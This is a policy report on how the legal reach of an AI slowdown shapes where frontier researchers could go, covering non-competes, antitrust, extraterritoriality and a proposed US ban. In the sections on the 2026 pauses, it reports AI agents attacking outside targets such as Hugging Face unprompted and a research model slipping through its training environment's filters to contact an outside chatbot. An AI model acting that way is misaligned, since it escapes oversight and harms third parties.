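# How the legal reach of an AI slowdown shapes where frontier researchers could go

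## Three kinds of slowdown and four places to go

An AI slowdown is a deliberate limit on the pace of frontier AI development, whether a pause of a few weeks or a lasting ban. "Frontier" refers to the most capable current general-purpose AI systems. Only a handful of organisations build them, according to *Leading AI companies*, a regularly updated set of databases from the research group Epoch AI. The best known are American or American-owned: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX.

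If these companies slowed down, by choice or because a law made them, some of their researchers might want to carry on with the same work elsewhere. Where they could lawfully do so depends on the legal form of the limit. A company's promise binds only the company. A law may cover activity on US soil, US citizens anywhere, a body of technical knowledge, or everything a US corporation owns. Each version leaves a different set of employers that researchers could lawfully join.

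### Who frontier researchers are, and what they carry

Frontier researchers are the scientists and engineers who design, train and test frontier AI systems. Company headcounts overstate their number because they include everyone on the payroll. Anthropic, for example, had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). The group that leads the work is far smaller. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) mapped the careers of about 60 named people across some 40 organisations and concluded that this network accounts for the founding, staffing and leadership of nearly the whole commercial field. They chose people in leading roles, which partly explains why the network is so dense.

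The movement of such people could matter to a slowdown because much of what they know is tacit, learned by doing the work and hard for anyone to write down, such as why a particular kind of training run tends to fail. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) cites direct evidence of "learning by hiring", in which firms gain technology by recruiting engineers from employers who know more. A confidentiality agreement can forbid a departing employee to pass on a document or a piece of code, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that neither such agreements nor trade secret law keeps general expertise and methods from travelling with the person.

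The clearest cases come from OpenAI. Between December 2020 and February 2021, a group of its senior researchers left over a disagreement about safety and founded Anthropic. One of them, Jared Kaplan, had originated the work on scaling laws, the formulas that predict how a model improves with more data and computing power, and both companies later built on it. The founders had partly hoped to moderate the race between laboratories, but Fletcher and Khan judge that the success of Anthropic's model Claude sped it up. A second group began leaving in October 2024 to start Thinking Machines Lab, taking hands-on knowledge of how OpenAI had shaped the behaviour of its GPT-4o model after the main training. New laboratories do not always keep the people they attract, however, and three of this group returned to OpenAI together in January 2026.

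It is uncertain how many researchers would leave the country. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed up 100 researchers of Chinese origin who were at US institutions in 2019 and had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were elsewhere. There was no slowdown in those years, though, and a limit on their work would give researchers a new reason to leave. The ten who went to China were also not ordinary researchers. One of them, Yang Zhilin, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, returned to China and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, released in July 2026, ranked alongside the flagship models of OpenAI and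 Anthropic.

China also depends less on returning talent than it once did. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, a September 2026 Carnegie Endowment study of more than 10,000 NeurIPS authors, found that 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States, compared with 27% and 46% three years earlier. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) reported on a Hoover Institution and Stanford study which found that China now produces frontier researchers who have never trained, worked or published abroad. A Chinese laboratory can therefore find strong researchers at home, but people who have trained a frontier model inside a US laboratory are harder to find there, and hiring even one might be worth a good deal.

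### How the question became practical in 2026

Calls for a pause go back at least to an open letter of 2023. On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies made a related request in a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support work with other countries on the technical means and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

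Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported 1,134 signatures on the day of publication, and the list later grew to 1,386. It includes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signatories did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them and said they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

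Their premise about automation also matters when researchers leave. If AI systems do a growing part of a laboratory's research, a researcher who resigns leaves those systems behind, and the researcher's tacit knowledge may be less useful without them.

Amodei went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must now slow the rate at which they improve their models. He was convinced because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, including the AI platform Hugging Face, without instructions to do so. Within nine hours, Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with the essay, though Hassabis added that the details needed working through (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). None of the endorsements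 Berkowitz quotes gives a date or a rate for the slowdown.

The plan itself has three steps:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic undertook to do this alone.
2. Coordination among democracies. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some useful forms of this are "legally challenging" and will require government support.
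3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies try to reach terms with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Pacing in this sense means that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm it.

The same day, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, publicised the counterargument that a slowdown lets adversaries catch up, and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down first without waiting for the government. Amodei had already partly conceded the point, saying that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. Anthropic has not fully accepted the dare. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interpreted the company's October share filing to mean that Anthropic will accept the evaluators on its own but will pace its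 development only if the whole industry does.

### Three kinds of slowdown

Amodei's three steps are all for companies or governments to take. Their effect on an individual who resigns would depend on which of three kinds of slowdown occurs.

A voluntary pause is one that companies adopt without a legal requirement, as in the short company pauses of 2026. A US statutory limit is a slowdown that Congress enacts and backs with federal penalties; the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would be one. An international limit rests on the laws of several countries. It can be an allied restriction, in which the United States and friendly countries adopt matching limits without China, or a global agreement, which is a treaty or similar arrangement that also binds China. Amodei's second step could be a joint voluntary pause or, if governments back it, an allied restriction. His third step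 would need a global agreement.

Every kind of slowdown needs a threshold, a level of computing power, capability or company size above which it applies. Work below the threshold stays open to everyone, so a researcher content with smaller models may have no reason to move.

### Four exits

An exit is a place where a researcher could lawfully continue the work that the slowdown limits. This definition excludes cases where the researcher takes stolen code or model files along.

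The nearest option is a US startup, as Anthropic and Thinking Machines both were at first. Another is a foreign office of a US firm, in London or Zurich for instance, where a researcher might keep the same employer and many of the same colleagues. A more distant option is a laboratory in an allied country, such as Mistral AI in France. Its three founders came from the European research units of US-owned companies: Arthur Mensch from Google DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix from Meta.

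The fourth exit is to Chinese and Gulf employers, such as Moonshot and the state-backed laboratories of the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. They belong together because an allied restriction might cover neither China nor the Gulf, although their relations with Washington differ greatly.

A researcher who can lawfully leave still needs an employer with enough computing power and, in a new country, a visa. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) cites Li, an analyst at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, as saying that elite researchers and founders may still have the networks and money to cross borders, while students and mid-career engineers become less mobile.

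### Five things a law can attach to

Territory is the usual starting point for a law's reach. If Congress banned training runs above some threshold in the United States, the ban would cover a data centre in Texas and everyone who works there, whatever their nationality, but it would not apply abroad. A law that applies to conduct outside the country's borders has extraterritorial reach, and the other four hooks are ways to give a law that reach.

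A law can apply to people based on their nationality or residence. The United States taxes its citizens on income they earn abroad, and on the same basis it could forbid them to do certain work abroad. Such rules often apply to "US persons", which usually means US citizens, permanent residents and US companies wherever they are, though each rule defines the term separately. Countries can also use nationality to decide whom to admit. According to the Carnegie Endowment study, US visa restrictions on Chinese graduate students are one likely reason more Chinese researchers now stay in China.

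Export controls target technical knowledge. In 2026 Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with such controls, as Nolan reported. They can apply even when nothing crosses a border. If an engineer in California explains controlled technology to a Chinese colleague at the next desk, US law can treat the conversation as an export to China, which lawyers call a deemed export.

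The fourth hook is corporate control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) identifies it as a Delaware company with its main offices in San Francisco, so a US rule addressed to Anthropic could require it to apply the same limit at its offices abroad. The legal form of those offices matters because a foreign branch is part of the US company, whereas a foreign subsidiary is a separate company under foreign law that the US company owns.

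Finally, a law can work through the hardware or the market an employer depends on. Under its foreign direct product rule, the United States controls goods made abroad with US technology, including most advanced AI chips. It could deny these chips to a laboratory in Abu Dhabi that trains models above the threshold, without claiming authority over the people who work there. It could also bar the laboratory's products from the US market. Such pressure has limits, however. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that chip shortages pushed Chinese developers towards more efficient methods.

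### Four researchers

Four invented researchers show how differently these hooks fall. Ruth is a US citizen, Jun is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, and Kavita is an Indian citizen with a green card, which makes her a permanent resident. All three work for a US laboratory in San Francisco. Owen, a British citizen, works in the same laboratory's London office. Each has only one citizenship, and each helps to train frontier models. US law could reach them in these ways:

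| | Territory | Nationality or residence | Technical knowledge | Corporate control | Hardware or market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, US citizen, San Francisco | While she is in the US | Anywhere in the world | Yes, if she shares it abroad or with foreign nationals | While she works for a US firm | Only through her employer |
| Jun, Chinese citizen on a work visa, San Francisco | While he is in the US | Usually not as a US person once he leaves | Yes, and what colleagues tell him may be a deemed export | While he works for a US firm | Only through his employer |
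| Kavita, Indian citizen with a green card, San Francisco | While she is in the US | Anywhere, as long as she keeps her permanent residence | Yes, much as for Ruth | While she works for a US firm | Only through her employer |
| Owen, British citizen, London | Only on visits to the US | Not as a US person | Yes, since technology sent to London is an export | While he works for a US firm | Only through his employer |

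Jun's position changes most with location. Some rules count anyone physically present in the United States as a US person, so he may count as one in San Francisco but not in Beijing. His visa also constrains him, because it ties his permission to work to a sponsoring employer, and a startup that wanted to hire him would have to sponsor him. Kavita's position is close to Ruth's as long as she keeps her green card, but she can give it up, which is much easier than renouncing citizenship.

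Corporate control is the most direct legal hook on Owen, and he can escape it by resigning. The other three can do the same if they join an employer that no US company owns. Restrictions on technology Owen has already received may still apply after he leaves.

Other governments also have legal grounds to restrict researchers. Britain can regulate what Owen does in London, and China could bind Jun even while he lives in California, because he is a Chinese citizen.

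## A voluntary pause by a few US laboratories

In a voluntary pause, researchers have to follow their employer's instructions only while they work there. If OpenAI tells a team to stop a training run, the team has to stop, but that duty ends for anyone who leaves the company. Researchers' employment contracts can still restrict them after they leave, subject to the law where they work, which for many frontier researchers is California law.

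### What binds an employee who leaves

Courts in most US states will enforce non-compete clauses that they find reasonable. These contract terms bar an employee from joining a rival for some time after leaving. California has refused to enforce them since 1872. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains a person from a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions, chiefly for owners who sell their company. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's Supreme Court applied the section even to a partial restriction, which barred a departing tax accountant from serving certain former clients for 18 months.

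Section 16600.5 of California's Business and Professions Code, in force since January 2024, makes employee noncompete clauses unenforceable wherever and whenever they were signed. An employer that tries to enforce one commits a civil violation, and the employee can sue for damages and legal costs. A laboratory in San Francisco therefore cannot avoid the law by having its staff sign their contracts in Texas.

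An employee may not work for a rival while still on the payroll, and confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law continue to protect a former employer's code and documents. Neither restriction stops a researcher from leaving for a new job.

Money probably does more than contract law to keep researchers from leaving. Laboratories pay them partly in shares that vest, or become theirs in instalments, typically over four years. A researcher who resigns 18 months into a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years keeps $1.5 million and gives up $2.5 million. California permits this because the researcher loses the shares by leaving, whatever they do next. A company may not make the loss depend on joining a competitor. In *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley Corp.* (1965), the state's Supreme Court struck down a term that ended a retired employee's pension if he went to work for a competitor.

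A rich rival can compensate the researcher for what they forfeit by leaving. In June 2025, Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, far more than most unvested grants could be worth. A startup can rarely match that in cash, but it can offer a larger ownership stake.

British law gives employers more power to keep departing staff from joining competitors. An English court will enforce a non-compete if the employer shows that it protects a legitimate interest, such as confidential information, and goes no further than is reasonably necessary. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had put some of its British staff under non-competes of up to a year and paid them during that time. The British government proposed a three-month cap on such clauses in 2023 but had not enacted it when it published a paper on further options in November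 2025.

If a London employee with a 12-month noncompete clause took a job in San Francisco, section 16600.5 would make the clause unenforceable in California, but an English court could still order the employee to respect it. The order's effect would depend on whether the employee had property in Britain or planned to return.

### Why the companies could not agree not to hire

The pausing companies might want to fill this gap themselves by agreeing not to hire each other's researchers until the pause ended. Such an agreement would be risky under antitrust law, and Silicon Valley companies have already faced legal action over similar ones.

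In September 2010 the US Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over agreements not to "cold call" one another's employees, and announced a settlement with all six the same day. The agreements it challenged were between pairs of companies and were milder than a hiring ban, since an Apple engineer who applied to Google unprompted could still get the job. The department nonetheless treated them as unlawful in themselves under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, because no joint project between the companies required them. The settlements barred such agreements for five years. Some 64,000 employees then pursued a class action, which Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe paid $415 million to settle in 2015. In 2016 the department warned, in guidance issued with the Federal Trade Commission, that it would criminally prosecute no-poach agreements not required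 by a joint project.

A safety motive would probably not make an agreement of this kind legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition led to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected that defence, holding that the Sherman Act does not allow defendants to argue that competition is itself harmful. Pausing laboratories could argue instead that a hiring ban was a necessary part of a legitimate joint safety project, which courts judge more leniently. That argument is untested for an AI slowdown, and few company lawyers would want to test it when losing could lead to criminal charges.

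The pause itself raises a similar problem if companies adopt it jointly, because rivals that agree on how fast to improve their products are limiting competition. Amodei most likely meant this when he warned that some forms of coordination are legally challenging. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

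OpenAI seems to treat standards and the pace of development differently. In a policy statement, it pledged to work with other laboratories on voluntary standards "with or without government support". On pace, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for collective action by laboratories combined with government intervention.

Each company may decide on its own not to recruit from a paused rival, provided it has no understanding with the others. But it would give up excellent candidates with no assurance that anyone else was doing the same. Even a lawful hiring ban among the paused companies would miss the researchers who matter most here, those who want to continue the work restricted by the pause. They have little reason to move from one paused laboratory to another, and the ban would not bind the employers more likely to attract them, which never joined the pause.

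### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic acted separately. Altman had, however, raised the idea of a joint pause with rival laboratories at a staff meeting, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Siddiqui thought a consensus would be hard to reach. A few weeks before that article, in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) had compared the industry's mood to a caution flag in motor racing, except that no formal agreement obliged anyone to slow down.

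The companies stopped less than the word "pause" suggests. The table refers to two stages of building a model. Pretraining is the first and largest, in which the model learns from a vast body of text and other data. Reinforcement learning comes later and improves the model by rewarding it for successful attempts at tasks.

| Company and date | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold afterwards | Smaller training runs and evaluations, other research, customer products |
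| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, and running them with tools | ChatGPT and the service through which developers use its models |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks. Use of each new frontier model in capability research, for the first 14 days after training | Safety and security work, including work that uses the new models |

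The August pause followed the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's internal rules class as critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a pause that varied by workload. The company halted some work immediately after the attack, restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, and then reviewed each workload separately. Many workloads that involved Astra were still waiting on 18 August, and safety research had priority. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) notes that the company had never before paused any part of its development over safety. Altman still expected new models soon and said the delay would affect later releases, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026) in the Chinese business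 outlet Yicai.

OpenAI began the September pause after a research model found a gap in the filters around its training environment and used it to contact an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot, the company planned to abandon that model's training run and start a new one with further alignment work. Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reported that the suspension applied only to internal development, so customers would not have noticed it. On 23 October, OpenAI announced that training had resumed without internet access, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI later gave the dates of the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

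Amodei said Anthropic had delayed pretraining mainly to secure its model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and to improve alignment, and that no security incident prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quoted him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, wrote that the delay moves the start from November to January at the earliest, and that Amodei presents the voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the systems that detect misuse.

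During at least one pause, a rival laboratory kept working. While OpenAI's reinforcement learning was paused in August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. An OpenAI researcher who did not want to wait two weeks might have continued similar work elsewhere in San Francisco.

There appears to be no public evidence that any researcher left to continue the paused work, and accounts of the three episodes name no one who did. Siddiqui listed employee resignations among the events that preceded OpenAI's more cautious mood in September, but did not connect them with a pause. Some Chinese web users quoted by Liu linked the August pause to recent departures of OpenAI managers, but they wondered instead whether safety had become a convenient explanation for a training run that was going badly.

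This silence is weak evidence because people take months to change jobs, often don't explain why, and had little reason to resign over a two-week pause that let most other research continue. Anthropic's delay is a better test because it is longer and affects all pretraining, but Amodei had announced it only days before Parekh wrote. None of these pauses shows how researchers would react to one that lasted a year.

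### The case that a pause drives researchers to rivals

*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, gives the fullest account of the worry that researchers will leave a laboratory that pauses. It considers a conditional pause, in which a laboratory stops developing more capable models once some danger sign appears. The people who train frontier models lose most from such a pause. They tend to have high status and long service, which helps them rally colleagues against the decision, and their knowledge and skills would help a competitor. A laboratory that expects them to leave if it pauses has a strong reason never to pause, and laboratories that pause anyway will lose staff to those that do not.

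Losing researchers could do harm beyond the laboratory they leave. If a pause spreads experienced people among companies that have not paused, more organisations may reach the dangerous stage, including some that would handle it badly.

The post opens with a disclaimer that its author knows almost nothing about how laboratories govern themselves, and it assumes that they have no real plans for a pause. Its remedies follow from that assumption:

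- Notice. The company tells staff when a pause looks likely within the next year, perhaps with the help of an internal prediction market, in which employees bet on the chance of one.
- Reassignment. It keeps an up-to-date plan of who would do what, so that fewer people find themselves without a role.
- Paid leave. Researchers who dislike the new work stay on the payroll without doing it, for several years if necessary.
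- Culture and commitments. The company treats small personal sacrifices for safety as admirable, and seeks matching promises from its rivals.

Another remedy, perhaps the most practical, is to pay employees mainly in money that keeps its value if capability work stops, as a reader proposed in a comment below the post. Shares in future profits give every employee a personal reason to oppose a pause, and another reader suggested buying them back. But unvested shares also make leaving expensive. A laboratory that paid entirely in cash would have calmer staff during a pause but less to keep them from leaving, unless it also deferred part of the cash.

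In California, paid leave keeps researchers away from rivals only for as long as they choose to take the money, because they can resign at any time and start a new job the next day. DeepMind reportedly also pays people in Britain not to work, but there the non-compete can keep them from joining a rival after they resign.

Reassignment has been put into practice more than the other options. According to Parekh's summary of Amodei's account, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from pretraining, reinforcement learning and related teams into alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving over 100 more, including several of its most senior capability leads. Beijing Business Today had earlier reported that the company shifted about 150 product engineers into safety and reliability work after a review of its own security incidents. One commenter on the LessWrong post had doubted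 that a large company could reassign so many people quickly, while another replied that software firms reorganise all the time. Anthropic's experience so far supports the second view, though keeping reassigned staff interested for a year is harder than moving them.

### November 2023 as a test

The post predicts that an overnight pause could provoke a backlash as large as the one that followed Altman's dismissal. OpenAI's board removed him as chief executive on 17 November 2023. Within hours three senior researchers resigned, including Jakub Pachocki, now the company's chief scientist. Three days later most of the staff signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered to hire him. The letter said Microsoft had assured them that it had positions for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, and Altman was back in charge within five days of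 his dismissal.

The episode strongly supports part of the argument. Nearly all of a frontier laboratory's staff were prepared to move together at a few days' notice, and no contract prevented them. The threat alone was enough to defeat the board. A chief executive thinking of imposing an unpopular pause has good reason to consider that staff could make the same threat.

The threat by OpenAI staff to leave for Microsoft in 2023 is weak evidence of how staff would respond to a pause. They were defending a popular leader against a board that had barely explained itself, and many stood to lose a large sum if a pending sale of employee shares, at a company valuation of about $86 billion, fell through. Microsoft was also an unusually convenient destination. It supplied OpenAI's computing power and held a licence to much of its technology, so the staff could have resumed something close to their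 old work. The mass move never took place, and nobody knows how many would have gone through with it.

In 2026 the leaders and a visible part of the workforce are on the same side. Pachocki himself signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement by employees of frontier companies. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that many of Anthropic's recruits had joined because of some responsible practice, and that rival companies tended to take an interest in the practice once candidates told them it was the reason. He has an obvious interest in saying this. A company that slows down might attract some researchers for the same reason that it loses others, but people who accept a safety practice when they are hired may feel differently when it stops their own project.

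Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to Parekh. This suggests that investors did not expect pacing to ruin the company. It is weak evidence, because it covers only one morning, Anthropic had listed its shares less than two weeks before, and investors may have liked other parts of the news. Still, the six-week delay plainly did not wipe out what employees own. An open-ended pause that let competitors take Anthropic's customers could affect the shares differently.

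### What a departing researcher leaves behind

All this assumes that researchers can be about as productive after they leave. That was a fair assumption in 2023 for anyone who moved to a well-funded employer. It is less safe now, because frontier research depends on two things that stay with the laboratory.

Computing power is one constraint. A researcher may know exactly how to run a large training job but be unable to do it without many advanced chips, which take money and time to secure. Yicai reported in August 2026 that Anthropic had signed a $10 billion computing contract with a single cloud startup. Few new companies could raise that much to fund their entire operations.

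The other is the laboratory's own unreleased models. Parekh describes the industry as halfway to full automation, with AI doing most of the work of designing experiments, writing code and grading results while people supervise. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model in capability research also suggests that these models contribute substantially to it, since the wait would otherwise make no sense. A researcher who resigns can use only the models on sale, and Anthropic may widen the gap between those and its internal models by pausing general releases.

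How much a researcher loses by moving depends on the destination. A startup begins without its own chips or unreleased models. It can rent chips and subscribe to released models, but it would be competing with laboratories whose internal tools are better than anything it can buy, and the leading companies' standard terms restrict the use of their models to develop competing ones. An unpaused frontier laboratory has its own chips and unreleased models. Since US frontier companies are seldom more than a few months apart in capability, a new recruit there might be working at nearly full speed within weeks.

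Automation may also make recruits less valuable. A commenter on the LessWrong post argued that self-improving AI would let laboratories substitute computing power for talent, so laboratories that never paused could manage without the people who refused to join them. If so, departures would harm a pause less than the post suggests, but the pause would not be much safer, because a rival that had not paused could pull ahead without hiring anyone.

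### Where the four researchers could go

Suppose the laboratory that employs Ruth, Jun, Kavita and Owen stops its largest training runs in all its offices for a year, while at least one US competitor continues its own.

Ruth, the US citizen in San Francisco, has the fewest obstacles. She can resign, give up her unvested shares, and join the competitor or found a company, and her old employer cannot use a non-compete to stop her. The pause does not prevent her from working abroad either. She could take a job in Paris, Abu Dhabi or Beijing if she obtained a visa, subject to the export and confidentiality rules that applied before the pause. Transferring to her employer's London office would not free her from the pause, because the company's promise applies there too.

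Kavita can make the same moves inside the United States, since a green card does not tie her to an employer. Going abroad would be riskier, because a long absence can lead the US authorities to conclude that she has given up her permanent residence. That gives her a reason to prefer a job in California.

Jun needs a new sponsor. If he holds an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, he can normally start a new job as soon as the new employer files a petition for him, without waiting for approval. If he resigns before finding a new employer, he generally has at most 60 days to find one. A large competitor handles such petitions routinely, but a company that three friends founded last month may struggle with them. China is the one place where he needs no work visa, so a pause that leaves him idle makes an offer from Beijing more attractive to him than to the others.

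Unlike the other three, Owen may be restricted by his employment contract. If his London contract contains an enforceable 12-month non-compete, it could keep him from joining an unpaused laboratory for the whole pause. Without such a clause, or if a court refused to enforce it, he could join the unpaused competitor's London office or a European laboratory. Moving to San Francisco would also require a US visa.

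For the three in California, the nearest options are a US startup and a US rival that has not paused. Either could be a few streets away, under the same state law, and neither requires them to move their families or send technology across a border. Frontier work would be easier to continue at the rival, which already has the chips and the internal models. A startup offers more control and perhaps more money, but its founders would first have to persuade someone to pay for the computing power.

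## A US law that limits work on US soil

Under a voluntary pause, researchers could continue their work at a US rival that hadn't paused or at a startup. A federal statute would bind those rivals and any startup above its threshold, and researchers who resigned would still be subject to it. Whether it also stopped them from continuing the work abroad would depend on how far Congress meant it to reach, which Congress often leaves unstated.

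### How courts decide whether a statute crosses the border

US courts presume that an Act of Congress applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. They reason that Congress usually has domestic problems in mind, and that applying US law abroad risks clashes with other countries' laws.

The presumption took its modern form in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). Australian investors who had bought the bank's shares in Australia sued in New York over an alleged fraud at its mortgage company in Florida. The Supreme Court ruled against them because it found no sign that the securities statute applied abroad. It held that the statute covered share purchases in the United States, so the alleged deception in Florida did not bring the Australian purchases under it.

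In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), the court set out the test in two steps:

1. Has Congress clearly indicated that the statute applies abroad? If so, it applies as far as Congress indicated.
2. If not, did the conduct that matters most to the statute take place in the United States? Courts call this the statute's "focus". If that conduct was domestic, the statute applies even though other events happened abroad.

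*Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023) tightened the second step. Hetronic, a US maker of remote controls for heavy machinery, had won about $96 million from former European distributors who used its trademarks, mostly on goods sold outside the United States. The Supreme Court set the award aside. Five justices held that the infringing conduct itself must happen in the United States. The other four would also have counted foreign sales that were likely to confuse American consumers.

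General wording rarely satisfies the first step. In *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum* (2013), the court held that words such as "any" do not overcome the presumption. Congress can say explicitly that a law applies abroad, as it did in the Atomic Energy Act, which forbids any person, "inside or outside of the United States", to take part in developing a nuclear weapon without authority.

An older exception covers some crimes against the government itself. Since *United States v. Bowman* (1922), courts have applied laws against such crimes abroad even when the laws do not expressly say they apply there. Prosecutors might invoke the exception against someone building an AI system to overthrow the US government, but an ordinary limit on training runs would be a poor fit for it.

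### Where a model is "developed"

Suppose Congress forbids anyone to "develop" a model above some threshold and adds nothing about conduct abroad. The ban then fails the first step, and its reach depends on where development takes place. That is awkward for AI, because engineers in one country can direct servers in another for a company based in a third. No court has applied the test to a training run, but the likely results are these:

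| Staff | Servers | Owner | Would the ban apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Texas | US company | Yes |
| San Francisco | Norway | US company | Probably, because people in the US design and control the run |
| London | Texas | US company | Probably, because the training itself happens in the US |
| London | Norway | US company | Probably not, because ownership is not development |
| London | Norway | British company | No, though a separate ban on deployment could keep the model out of the US |

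Patent law offers a rough guide to the mixed cases. In *NTP v. Research in Motion* (2005), a federal appeals court held that US customers used BlackBerry's email system in the United States, even though its relay was in Canada, because they controlled the system and benefited from it in the United States. The court also held that nobody could infringe the patents on a *method* in the United States if one of the steps took place in Canada. A company charged with developing a model could similarly argue that an essential step took place abroad, on its Norwegian servers. Congress could prevent this defense by separately banning acts such as designing a run, directing it or supplying computing power for it.

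*Abitron* also weakens the argument that the law can reach work on a foreign model because the model is dangerous to Americans. Under the majority's approach, a harmful effect in the United States does not turn work in London into domestic conduct, even if that danger is the whole reason for the law.

Where a researcher physically works therefore matters more than where the employer is based. Someone who leaves a San Francisco laboratory for one in Paris but keeps working from an apartment in San Francisco is still working on US soil.

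### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most restrictive proposal before Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause.

The ban covers superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar issued before they introduced the bill, defines this as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The summary also includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The introduced version seems slightly narrower. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it requires a system to beat human performance in most domains, not just match it.

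The ban also covers systems that fall well short of superintelligence. Del Schlangen, who criticized the bill in the libertarian magazine Reason, found that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six "precursor" characteristics. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Since the sponsors had said that current models can automate such research, Schlangen concluded that the bill would outlaw systems the frontier laboratories already have. That conclusion seems right if "automate" includes doing part of the research, but it is much less clear if the word means doing all of it.

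The pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more arithmetic operations. Stan reports that it would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies that build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. They would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

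Individuals who broke these rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face forced dissolution, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Schlangen notes that the criminal penalties also cover reckless violations. An engineer who ignored obvious signs that a model was acquiring a banned trait could therefore be guilty without having intended that result.

The sponsors' summary addresses foreign development through international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls, and does not describe any crime committed abroad. Roll Call reports that the new department would have to work with the State Department to pursue such agreements. Stan, who links to the full text, describes a ban on superintelligence "in the US". Based on these descriptions, the bill would probably not apply to a researcher who emigrated and joined a foreign laboratory.

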